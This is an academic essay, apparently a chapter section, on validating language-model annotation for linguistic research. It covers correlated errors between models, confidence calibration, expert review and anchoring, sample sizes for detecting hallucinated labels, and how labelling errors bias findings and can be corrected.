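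Random choice is a low standard for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers would tempt anyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

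These studies tested knowledge and forecasting, so their figures don't give a rate for annotation. On the Old English noun task, Tichý and colleagues found that models from the same family mostly resembled each other in their labels. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026), which discusses annotation in the study of culture, also warns that agreement between models doesn't show that they are independent. It recommends using models from different families, varying the prompts and having people check selected items.

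Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated two-label tasks from 14 political science studies and found that different annotators, human and machine, tended to disagree about the same texts. A linguist can therefore use disagreement between models to find ambiguous texts or unclear guidelines. Disagreement can also expose some memory shortcuts, such as the occupations that only GPT-5.6 Luna supplied in Wang and Song's experiment. It would have been less reliable for detecting guesses about gender, because all three models sometimes made them.

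Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted errors that it also made.

### Asking how confident the model is

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the labels given with 80% confidence are correct. Tichý and colleagues measure calibration by sorting labels into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

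A well-calibrated run can be much more useful than an overconfident one. Suppose two runs each contain 1,000 labels, of which 900 are right. In the calibrated run, the model gives 800 labels with 95% confidence, of which 760 are right, and 200 with 70% confidence, of which 140 are right. A linguist who checked only those 200 would find 60 of the 100 errors. In the overconfident run, the model gives all 1,000 labels with 99% confidence. This is 9 points too high, and because the confidence is the same for every label, the linguist can't use it to decide which labels to check first.

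Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. If the model in the second run had given every label with 90% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the linguist couldn't have used that confidence to separate right labels from wrong ones. Cook and Song therefore also measured discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Methods that need only the model's text output, such as asking for its confidence or sampling ten answers, scored between 0.57 and 0.66. Methods that used the probabilities of the label's tokens scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Asking for confidence in words, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", gave the best calibration but significantly worse discrimination.

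This is a disadvantage for users of closed-source chat models, who often can't see those probabilities. One exception is Jev 1.13.0, a commercial model built for classification, which returns a probability for every label on a list of up to 255. In Cook and Song's tests, the best open-weight models matched Jev in accuracy and discrimination but were generally less well calibrated. However, Jev was the least accurate model on Tichý and colleagues' task of correcting learners' prepositions, so well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee accurate labels.

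Confidence also doesn't reliably show when a model has labelled from memory instead of from the text. A model can justifiably assign high confidence to the label "entertainer" for Sheryl Crow even though the garden sentence doesn't support it.

### Reconstructing the text from its label

None of these checks shows whether the labels describe the texts. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test that compares labels with texts without using human labels. If "negative" is a valid label for a passage, new passages that a model writes to be negative should resemble the original.

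In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled a passage and then wrote 100 new ones from the label and a broad description of the original's content, style and length. Another program turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the new passages were to the original. To set a pass mark, Hansen measured how similar passages written from the same label were to one another. A label failed if the original's similarity score was below the 5th percentile of these values.

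The result counts only if the model also meets two conditions:

- *Backtranslation*: when the model labels the passages it has just written, it must return the label it started from at least 90% of the time.
- *Separation*: passages that the model writes from different labels must differ measurably in meaning.

On five financial texts, the model's labels for positive, neutral or negative sentiment all passed backtranslation. With five grades of sentiment, the two "mostly negative" labels failed, because the model returned that label for only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to be mostly negative. Three of five labels for clarity also failed. The test correctly rejected a label that said a bank's filing discussed investments, but it also rejected a correct label for a passage that mentioned advanced technology.

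Hansen then applied the test to 200 sentences from financial news that people had already labelled for sentiment. Excluding sentences that didn't meet the two conditions left 166. When all the human annotators had agreed on a sentence, 82% of the model's labels passed the test and 92% matched the human label. When human agreement was low, 68% passed and 65% matched.

These averages don't show how often the test results conflicted with the human labels. The published counts add up to 104 passes among the 130 labels that matched the human label (80%) and 21 among the 36 that didn't (58%). If the human labels were right, the test missed more than half of the model's errors. Hansen argues that some of the human labels were doubtful. For instance, annotators had labeled a sentence about restructuring costs of 30 million euros as neutral, although the news might well lower a company's share price.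 The test can't settle such cases, because it doesn't establish which definition of "neutral" is right.

According to Hansen, one kind of error passes every part of the test. If a model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them, the reconstructed text will still match the original. Hansen considers this very unlikely, which is reasonable for a familiar distinction such as sentiment but less so for a specialised linguistic category. If a model labels clauses using a definition of "free adjunct" that differs from the scheme's, it may use the same definition when it writes them.

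The test also needs labels that affect the meaning of a whole passage. Knowing that a passage contains a plural noun hardly helps anyone reconstruct it, so the test suits sentiment or topic much better than word class or lemma. Where it applies, it can show without human labels that a model uses a category consistently and that the category captures something about the text, but not that the model's category matches the one in the linguist's guidelines.

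## What can validation by linguists catch, and what can it miss?

A linguist can read a clause and judge whether it fits the study's definition of a free adjunct. No automatic check can establish this, so expert validation is the main defence against unsupported labels and misclassifications. But linguists usually check only a small sample, and seeing the model's label first can influence their judgment.

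### Designing the check

Reliable validation starts with a random sample of the texts that the model will label. At least two linguists label the sample independently, without seeing the model's answers. They use the same guidelines and label options as the model, including any abstention label. If they disagree, they discuss the item or ask a third expert to decide. Researchers compare the linguists' labels with the model's only after these disagreements are resolved.

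A random sample may contain very few examples of a rare category or an unusual kind of text, so the linguist should sample these separately. Among Tichý and colleagues' eighteenth-century letters, for instance, models generally did worst on one by a lower-class woman. A study comparing social classes needs to check enough letters from each class to detect such a difference.

The sample should also be separate from the examples the linguist used to develop the prompt. Míguez-Rego (2026), in *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation*, tested whether Claude models could pick out a rare sense of the Galician noun *pobo*. Three linguists independently labelled 300 corpus lines, and their majority vote provided a sound reference. But Míguez-Rego revised the prompt until one model found more than 95% of the target cases in that reference, and then reported results for the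 same 300 lines, so the models might do less well on new ones.

Annotators can judge examples without seeing the model's answers and still use those answers afterwards. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project on classifying speakers by their attributes, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgment, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model identified some examples that people had overlooked. For example, it labelled the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as *vegetarian*. The researchers accepted the label, though a meat-eater ordering for a vegetarian friend could say the same thing.

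Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it. Suppose a model matches the human labels on 950 of 1,000 items, but both are wrong on 30 of those. An expert reviews the 50 mismatches and decides that the model was right on 20 of them. Its measured accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, although it was right on only 940 items, or 94%. To find such shared errors, the expert also has to review a random sample of the matches.

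In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue that experts should help build reference data from the start, not only review it at the end. Their cases come from medicine and politics, but the argument also applies to linguistics, because someone has to decide which distinctions matter and what counts as evidence for them before anyone can call a label wrong.

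### When reviewers see the model's answer first

Many projects skip the independent labelling and ask people to approve or correct the model's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect of this in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main part used 200 extracts from recorded conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and could give an extract more than one. Five people labelled each extract, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

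One group worked without help. Each of the others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a list of suggestions, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options in the form. In the group without help, the majority gave only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. In the groups that saw GPT-4's labels, the figure was 81% to 87%. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people gave also rose, from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

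The workers took no less time than the unaided group and failed the comprehension questions about as often, so they weren't just clicking through. They also felt more confident.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 output against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about the conversations. The label "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 extracts according to the unaided workers and 19 according to those who saw the suggestions, which made it one of the more common motives for getting vaccinated instead of the rarest.

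This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have drawn the assisted workers' attention to things they had missed. But labels that follow the model's suggestions can't serve as an independent test of the model. High agreement between reviewers doesn't solve this problem, because they all saw the same suggestions.

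Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 items and the reviewers, who see its labels, correct only 40 of them. The model's reported accuracy would be 96%, when its true accuracy is 90%.

Linguists may be harder to influence than crowdworkers, a question Schroeder and colleagues leave open. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), which examined how anchoring affects evaluations of taggers and parsers, cites earlier research that found it in experts too, although to a lesser degree. The paper adds that most published figures for expert agreement on English parsing came from procedures that allowed anchoring. Some of the human agreement rates that researchers compare with models' scores may therefore be too high.

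*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) compared annotators who corrected the output of an accurate parser with annotators who analysed the sentences from scratch. Correction was faster and gave more consistent results, with no loss of quality.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. An accurate parser makes few errors for an annotator to accept, and syntactic annotation usually follows detailed rules. GPT-4's suggestions concerned motives and feelings, where several labels could be plausible. Correcting a model's labels is therefore a reasonable way to produce a dataset if an independent sample has already shown that the model is accurate on the task, but it is a poor way to test that accuracy.

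### What linguists catch

Linguists are good at recognising invented forms, even where a dictionary lookup does badly. A linguist who knows Old English can reject a plausible headword that never existed and accept *mann*, which was missing from the dictionary in Tichý and colleagues' validator. For a little-documented language with no full dictionary, a linguist's judgement may be the only way to tell a new but correct gloss from an invented one.

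They also notice when a model breaks an instruction but produces something that looks correct. When modernising early spelling, the models were supposed to leave proper names unchanged, but the best model changed *Iuppyter* to *Jupiter*. *Jupiter* is in modern dictionaries, so a reader who didn't know the rule would accept it. The change would remove the evidence from a study of how printers spelled classical names.

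Reading the errors together can reveal a pattern. In the task on adverbial *-ing* clauses, most errors involved clauses introduced by a preposition, as in "by removing the jacket", which the models often labelled as free adjuncts. Errors in one direction matter more than the same number of random errors, because they make free adjuncts look more common than they are. They are also easier to fix, since the linguist can add a rule or an example to the prompt.

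The same reading also exposes faults in the reference labels. When Tichý and colleagues rechecked the 318 *-ing* clauses, they found two wrong reference labels and 15 clauses that were arguably ambiguous. The best model differed from the reference on only six clauses, fewer than the 17 doubtful ones. A difference of two or three clauses between the top models is therefore almost no evidence of which is better.

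Other references also had faults. The reference for early modern spelling changed *oft* to *often*, although *oft* is an English word with its own dictionary entry. It also allowed only one modern form of *Gayle*, although both *gaol* and *jail* are possible. Some reference lemmas for Old English contained two forms separated by a slash, such as *heofon/heofone*, so no single answer could match them. The corpus also had the Latin word *pater* tagged as a foreign word in some places and as a name in others.

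Human annotators can even reveal a fault in the annotation scheme. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and models whether uses of *they* on Reddit were plural, generic or singular. A generic *they* refers to anyone of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt", while a singular *they* refers to one specific person. The guidelines classed *everyone* and *no one* as plural, but also described statements about all members of a group as generic. Many people followed the second rule and explained why in their comments, while the models tended to follow the explicit instruction to class these words as plural.

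Counting "generic" as correct for the three items raised the better annotators' average only from 78.5% to 79.7%, so the fault in the scheme explains little of the gap between people and models. But it led Hartmann to revise the scheme, which the models' answers would not have done because they simply followed it. A project that validates a model can also find such faults by asking its linguists to comment on difficult items.

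### How reliable are the linguists?

Two specialists can differ considerably even on a well-defined task. On Tichý and colleagues' task with ambiguous Middle English forms, such as *loues* for "loaves" or "loves", an experienced postgraduate reached 93% accuracy and a professor reached 99%.

Using the postgraduate's labels as the reference would have made a good model look worse than it was. Suppose the model is right on 99% of items and the postgraduate on 93%, with unrelated errors. Both are right on only about 92% of items, so the model would score about 92%, even though it would be right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. Validation therefore needs a second linguist, particularly when the model is strong.

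Hartmann's study shows how much validation depends on the choice of annotators. It compared labels from 73 people with those from more than 40 combinations of model and prompt on 174 comments, of which each person labelled 48. The annotators included local students who had done well in linguistics classes and crowdworkers who reported their own expertise.

| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single person | 95.7% |
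| Best model (Kimi K3 with web search) | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of students and self-described experts | 86.2% |
| Local students, average | 80.8% |
| Better annotators, after screening for attention, average | 78.5% |
| Crowdworkers without claimed expertise, average | 69.0% |
| Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English, average | 68.5% |

People who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because the recruitment site's category, "English language", was so broad. Readers therefore learn little from a report that "experts validated the labels" unless it also includes who the experts were and how well they performed on the task.

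The best person's lead is less secure than it looks, because it rests on about two errors in 48 items and Hartmann picked the highest of 73 scores. But luck with easy items doesn't explain the lead, since no model scored above 90% on the same items.

The reference labels also limit what these scores can show. Hartmann assigned them, and a colleague's labels agreed with them at a kappa of 0.83. With three categories of roughly equal size, this means the two linguists agreed on about 89% of items. Kimi K3 matched Hartmann more often than the colleague did. Above 89%, a higher score may reflect closer agreement with Hartmann's reading as much as a better analysis.

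Agreement can be far lower on more subjective tasks. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) examines evaluative language in TED talks. Its annotation scheme distinguishes Affect (feelings), Judgement (assessments of people's behaviour or character) and Appreciation (assessments of things and events). Twenty-four students of linguistics and translation labelled the sentences of 22 talks, two students per talk. One senior linguist labelled 440 of the sentences, and these labels served as the reference for three open-weight models.

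The table gives average values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can cover more than two annotators.

| Annotators compared | Is it evaluative? | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| The two students and the senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the senior linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
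| Llama and the senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Imamovic and colleagues conclude that the models agreed with the senior linguist more closely than the students did on all three categories. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because their agreement figure covers the senior linguist and both students, so it also includes disagreements between the students. With only one senior linguist, we don't know how well a second would have agreed with the first.

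People and models found some of the same categories hard. Agreement was lowest on Judgement among the students and for two of the three models. The models recognised 84% to 90% of the sentences that the senior linguist had labelled Affect, but only 16% to 22% of those labelled Judgement, which they often labelled Affect instead. The students disagreed for several reasons. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Judgement, perhaps because *weird* so often describes people, and the other chose Appreciation, because the speaker is assessing a period of time. In longer sentences, two students sometimes labelled different clauses. The guidelines didn't say whether to label stated or implied evaluation, so the students weren't really to blame for some of these disagreements.

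Because of this overlap, human labels can be least dependable for the categories where a model most needs checking. Agreement among the annotators isn't a sufficient safeguard either. On talks about entertainment, the two students agreed fairly well on which sentences were evaluative, but agreement was among the lowest once the researchers included the senior linguist.

### How many items to check

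Suppose a linguist checks 300 random labels and finds no hallucinations. If the true hallucination rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the check therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 1%, or about 10,000 hallucinations in a corpus with a million labels.

A random sample can also miss rare categories entirely. If a category makes up 0.5% of the data, a random sample of 200 items has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. Linguists checking that sample would be unable to judge how well the model handles the category.

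| Random items checked, with no hallucinations found | Highest rate still plausible | Hallucinations this allows in a million labels | Chance of no example from a category making up 0.5% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 | 61% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 14,900 | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | Under 0.1% |

A random sample of 1,000 items would contain only about five examples of a category that makes up 0.5% of the data, too few to estimate an error rate for that category. A linguist would need to check about 10,000 random items to get 50 examples, so it makes more sense to sample the category separately.

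One way to choose items for validation is to draw a fixed number from each category the model assigned. Suppose a model gives 995,000 items a common label and 5,000 a rare one, and a linguist checks 200 of each. The linguist finds 2 errors among the common labels (1%) and 40 among the rare ones (20%). Weighted by the size of each category, the estimated overall error rate is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 20%, or about 1.1%. The unweighted rate, 42 out of 400 (10.5%), is too high because rare labels make up half the sample but only 0.5% of the data.

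That low overall rate can hide a serious problem with the rare category. About 4,000 of the 5,000 rare labels are correct, but 1% of the common labels are wrong, which is 9,950 errors. If the scheme has only these two labels, every one of those errors is a missed example of the rare category, and the model has missed more than twice as many examples as it found. A linguist who checked only the 5,000 rare labels would not find any of the missed examples.

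These figures assume that the linguist recognises every hallucination in the sample. If the linguist notices only half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 is still consistent with a hallucination rate as high as about 2%. If the linguist accepts every hallucination of a certain kind, checking a larger sample will not reveal them.

### Labels that experts accept because they are true

Labels that a model supplies from memory, without support in the text, can pass an expert's check because the expert knows the same facts. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the famous person named in the text. Wang and Song point out that checking a random sample doesn't help much, since it will rarely include a text that names a famous person but says almost nothing about them.

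The same can happen when a specialist checks the dialect label of a well-known Middle English passage and remembers where editors place it. Greater expertise may be a disadvantage here, because a professor will recognise more passages than a student.

The remedy is to ask linguists which words support a label, rather than whether the label is right. For example, they would find no words to underline as evidence for *entertainment* in a sentence about Sheryl Crow's garden. Imamovic and colleagues also recommend that annotators mark the expression behind each label, but because they couldn't tell which part of a sentence the students had judged. Marking works less well when the evidence is an absence, such as the missing subject of a free adjunct. The linguist can then write down the reason for the label instead.

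The choice of items can make this kind of error impossible to detect. Hartmann left out comments in which the number of *they* was completely ambiguous. This is reasonable for comparing people with models, but the 94.5% therefore doesn't show what Kimi K3 does when the text doesn't determine the answer. Hartmann cites a 2025 study by Shore and colleagues, in which models could recognise an ambiguous pronoun when asked about ambiguity but tended to give a definite answer when asked what the pronoun referred to.

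A linguist can fill this gap by adding items for which the correct label is "cannot determine". One way is to cut some concordance lines short, just before the words that settle the label, and have a colleague confirm that the label can no longer be determined. If the model abstains on all of 50 such lines, its rate of unsupported labels on similar lines is probably below 6%. The test takes little work and covers cases that may be rare in a random sample.

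### Cases that nobody reads

Omissions are easy to miss when a model acts as a filter. In modern Galician, *pobo* normally means "people", but some speakers use it for a town or village, a sense borrowed from Spanish and not accepted in standard Galician. To study this second sense, a linguist has to separate it from thousands of ordinary uses. Míguez-Rego told the models to keep every line in which *pobo* meant or might mean a settlement and to discard the rest. A linguist would then read only the lines they kept.

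By majority vote, the three linguists kept 37 of the 300 lines. The table shows some of the models' results, with accuracy calculated from the published counts. The F2 score combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, because a linguist can remove a wrongly kept line later but never sees a wrongly discarded one:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

| Model | Target lines missed (of 37) | Other lines wrongly kept | Accuracy | F2 |
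|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 0 | 95.3% | 0.673 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 18 | 92.3% | 0.808 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 28 | 90.7% | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shown 100 labelled examples | 0 | 11 | 96.3% | 0.944 |

Checking only the lines that a model keeps cannot reveal the relevant lines it discarded, and Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest example. A linguist who checked all 23 lines it kept would find no errors and might conclude that the filter was perfect, although it had discarded 14 of the 37 relevant lines. Its accuracy was also higher than that of Claude Opus 4.5 (95.3% against 90.7%), even though Opus 4.5 missed no relevant lines. Míguez-Rego estimates that in the full set of 6,293 lines, Sonnet 4 would lose 294 of 776 relevant lines.

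Reading a random sample of the discarded lines would have exposed the problem. About 5% of the lines that Sonnet 4 discarded were relevant, so a sample of 100 would contain about five of them, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. At the linguists' average speed, reading 100 lines would take about 35 minutes, compared with almost 37 hours for the whole set.

Míguez-Rego's claim that Opus 4.5 lost no information is too strong. The model found all 37 target lines, but it could still miss nearly 8% of such lines in general, or about 60 in the full set. The linguists' reference judgements are also uncertain. They were unanimous on 89% of the lines they discarded but only 73% of those they kept, so ten of the 37 target lines depended on a vote of two to one.

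The design does handle unclear evidence well. Lines with too little context count as lines to keep, so a model that follows the instructions passes them to a linguist instead of guessing. The linguist can then look up more of the text.

The results also show why linguists have to repeat their checks when the model changes. Given the same prompt and lines, Sonnet 4 kept 23 lines, all of them relevant, while Sonnet 4.5 kept 50, including 18 that it should have discarded. A linguist who trusted every line Sonnet 4.5 kept, based on the earlier results, would have been wrong about more than a third of them. Rerunning the old sample can quickly reveal such a change, but to estimate the new error rate, linguists need to label a few hundred new lines without seeing the model's answers.

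## How do hallucinated labels change a study's findings?

Even when 98% of a model's labels are right, the wrong ones can make a real change in a language look smaller, hide it, or make a change appear where none happened. The effect depends on how rare the feature is and whether the errors are spread evenly across the groups that a study compares. Researchers can correct many estimates using a random sample labelled by experts, but the corrected estimates are less precise.

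### Counting a rare construction

Two rates determine how a model's errors affect a count. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of true examples that the model labels as examples. Specificity is the share of everything else that the model correctly leaves out. The share that the model reports is then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the true examples that the model finds, and the second is the false ones that it adds.

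Suppose a construction fills 2% of the slots where it could occur, and the model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. In 100,000 slots there are 2,000 true examples, and the model labels 1,900 of them correctly. It also labels 2% of the other 98,000 slots as examples, which adds 1,960 false ones, for a total of 3,860. Although 97.9% of all its labels are right, about half of these examples are false, and the construction's measured frequency is 3.86% instead of 2%.

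The table compares this result with three possible results for a later period.

| | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 2% | 95% | 98% | 3.86% |
| Later period: the construction doubles | 4% | 95% | 98% | 5.72% |
| Later period: only the specificity changes | 2% | 95% | 96% | 5.82% |
| Later period: both change | 4% | 95% | 99.9% | 3.90% |

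In the second row, a real doubling looks like a rise of 48%. In the third, the reported share rises by 51% although usage hasn't changed. A linguist who saw only the reported shares couldn't tell these two cases apart. In the last row, the model adds so few false examples in the later period that the doubling almost disappears from the reported shares.

A bigger corpus would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. With 100,000 slots, the usual 95% interval around 3.86% runs from 3.74% to 3.98%, which excludes the true value of 2%. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, borrow the phrase "precisely inaccurate" for such results. In a simulated example from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, 90% of the labels were right, but the 95% confidence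 intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

False examples matter most when the construction is rare, because the model has so many other slots to mislabel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the reported share is too high when the true share is below a certain level and too low when it is above that level. With the rates used here, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is about 29%.

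In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, GPT-5 labelled 44,527 of the 143,933 lines containing *consider* as evaluative, or 31%. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 98%, the true share would be about 30%, so the errors would hardly affect the total. But the study also traces three forms of complement through twenty decades and five genres, and a form that was rare in some decade or genre would be as vulnerable to these errors as a construction that makes up 2% of the lines.

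### Errors that differ between groups

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both periods, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the example, a true difference of 2 points becomes 2 × 0.93, or 1.86. Equal error rates therefore shrink a difference, but apart from chance they can't create one. A false difference can appear when the rates differ, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that a model may do worse on particular linguistic styles or demographic groups.

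Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 medical records to compare errors spread evenly across patients with errors concentrated in one group. In the simulation, a new drug multiplied the odds of a bad reaction by 2.7. The first simulated annotator flipped 15% of labels at random, which lowered the estimate to 1.9. The second was almost 94% accurate but missed a quarter of the reactions among patients who took the drug and only 1% among the others, which lowered the estimate to 1.4. The third was also almost 94% accurate, but the reactions it missed were mostly among patients who hadn't taken the drug, which raised the estimate to 4.2. The two more accurate annotators produced worse estimates than the one that made random errors, and in opposite directions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same point about labels that are 95% accurate.

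Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from language models. The first was a trial of a literacy programme, in which trained raters had scored children's essays. With the human scores, the effect of the programme was 0.44. With scores from eight models, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. gpt-oss-120b agreed best with the human raters, but another model's scores gave an effect closer to the original. In the second study, crowdworkers had coded economic news on Russian state television, and their labels showed that the reports tended to credit officials with good news. Labels from some models reproduced this finding, while labels from others suggested that the reports tended to blame officials for bad news.

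Sociolinguists have met the problem with a much simpler program, trained on acoustic measurements to decide whether speakers from Southland, New Zealand, pronounced the /r/ in words such as *car*. It was right on 89% of the women's tokens and 82% of the men's, but its errors would bias a comparison of the two. It detected 51% of the /r/s that women pronounced and 65% of those that men pronounced (its sensitivity), and it correctly labeled 96% of women's tokens without /r/ and 91% of men's (its specificity). If women and men in a new sample both pronounced /r/ a quarter of the time, a program with these rates would label about 16% of the women's tokens and 23% of the men's as having /r/. The men in the training data did pronounce /r/ more often, and the program had apparently learned to use signs of a male voice, such as pitch, as evidence of /r/.

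### Where hallucinations cluster

Models produce unsupported labels where a text lacks evidence, and such texts are spread unevenly across a corpus. Hallucination is therefore especially likely to produce errors that differ between groups.

Fame is the best-documented cause. In Wang and Song's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied missing occupations for 17% of the public figures and for none of the synthetic names. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts about famous people and 1,000 about unknown people, and 300 texts in each group state an occupation. If the model labels those correctly and supplies missing occupations at the same rates as in the experiment, it will report an occupation in 419 texts about famous people and 300 about unknown people. Although 94% of the labels would be right, the researcher would wrongly conclude that texts about famous people are 40% more likely to mention work.

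Hallucination rates also differ between genres, as Qwen2.5-72B's rate of invalid trees did, and between languages, as GlossLM's rate of illegal glosses did. Those differences were much larger than the two-point difference in specificity that created a false change in the example.

The error rate may also depend on text length, period and variety, although this is an inference from how hallucination arises. Short texts contain less evidence, so a model that guesses will guess more often in headlines than in essays. With long sentences, the risk is that the model alters the input. Older texts and varieties that people seldom write down have unfamiliar spellings, and the training data probably contain fewer texts like them. When a study compares periods or varieties, the error rate may therefore differ between the groups it compares.

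A shift in labeling errors can also look like a plausible change in the language. If a model guesses "singular" whenever a noun's number is unclear, and ambiguous noun endings became more common over time, the labels will show a gradual rise in singular nouns, which a linguist could easily explain as a real change in usage.

### How often do conclusions change?

In September 2025, a research team used the term "LLM hacking" for reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. The team measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions.

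The team repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For every hypothesis, it ran the same statistical test once with human labels and once with a model's labels. The table shows how often the model's labels led to a different conclusion.

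| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so that hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally. Random labels seldom produced a false difference (first column), because they are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels did so more than three times as often, which suggests that its errors were correlated with the groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

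High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, the team found cases where the F1 score was 93% but half the conclusions were wrong. On another, they found cases where the F1 score was 96% but 16% of the conclusions were wrong. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. The figure was still 70% with only the seven best models. A linguist who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest pattern may unintentionally get a false result in the same way.

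Another team has proposed a safeguard that suits closed-source models because their providers replace them often. The researcher publishes a fixed prompt and analysis plan, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so the prompt can't be tuned to that model. In tests on two tasks with known answers, manipulated results failed to carry over to the next model in about 73% of cases.

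The experiment shows that a good score on the labels is weak evidence for the conclusion drawn from them, but the 31% isn't an estimate for linguistic annotation with current models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and larger models in the experiment did better than smaller ones. About half the hypotheses compared texts with and without some keyword, which isn't how most researchers choose their questions. The measure is strict near the significance threshold, where a tiny change in the labels can turn a significant result into a non-significant one. The team also didn't separate hallucinations from misclassifications.

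### Correcting a share

If a linguist knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the observed share can be turned round:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first period in the example, this correction gives (0.0386 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate from imperfect test results how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels from language models.

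The two rates have to be estimated from a random sample that experts have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates makes the corrected share uncertain too. The corrected share can even be negative. If a model with a specificity of 98% reported the construction in only 1% of slots, the corrected share would be about −1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the formula to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero.

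Despite these problems, the correction can work well. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and experts had labelled 200 items. The corrected confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while those from the uncorrected labels almost never did.

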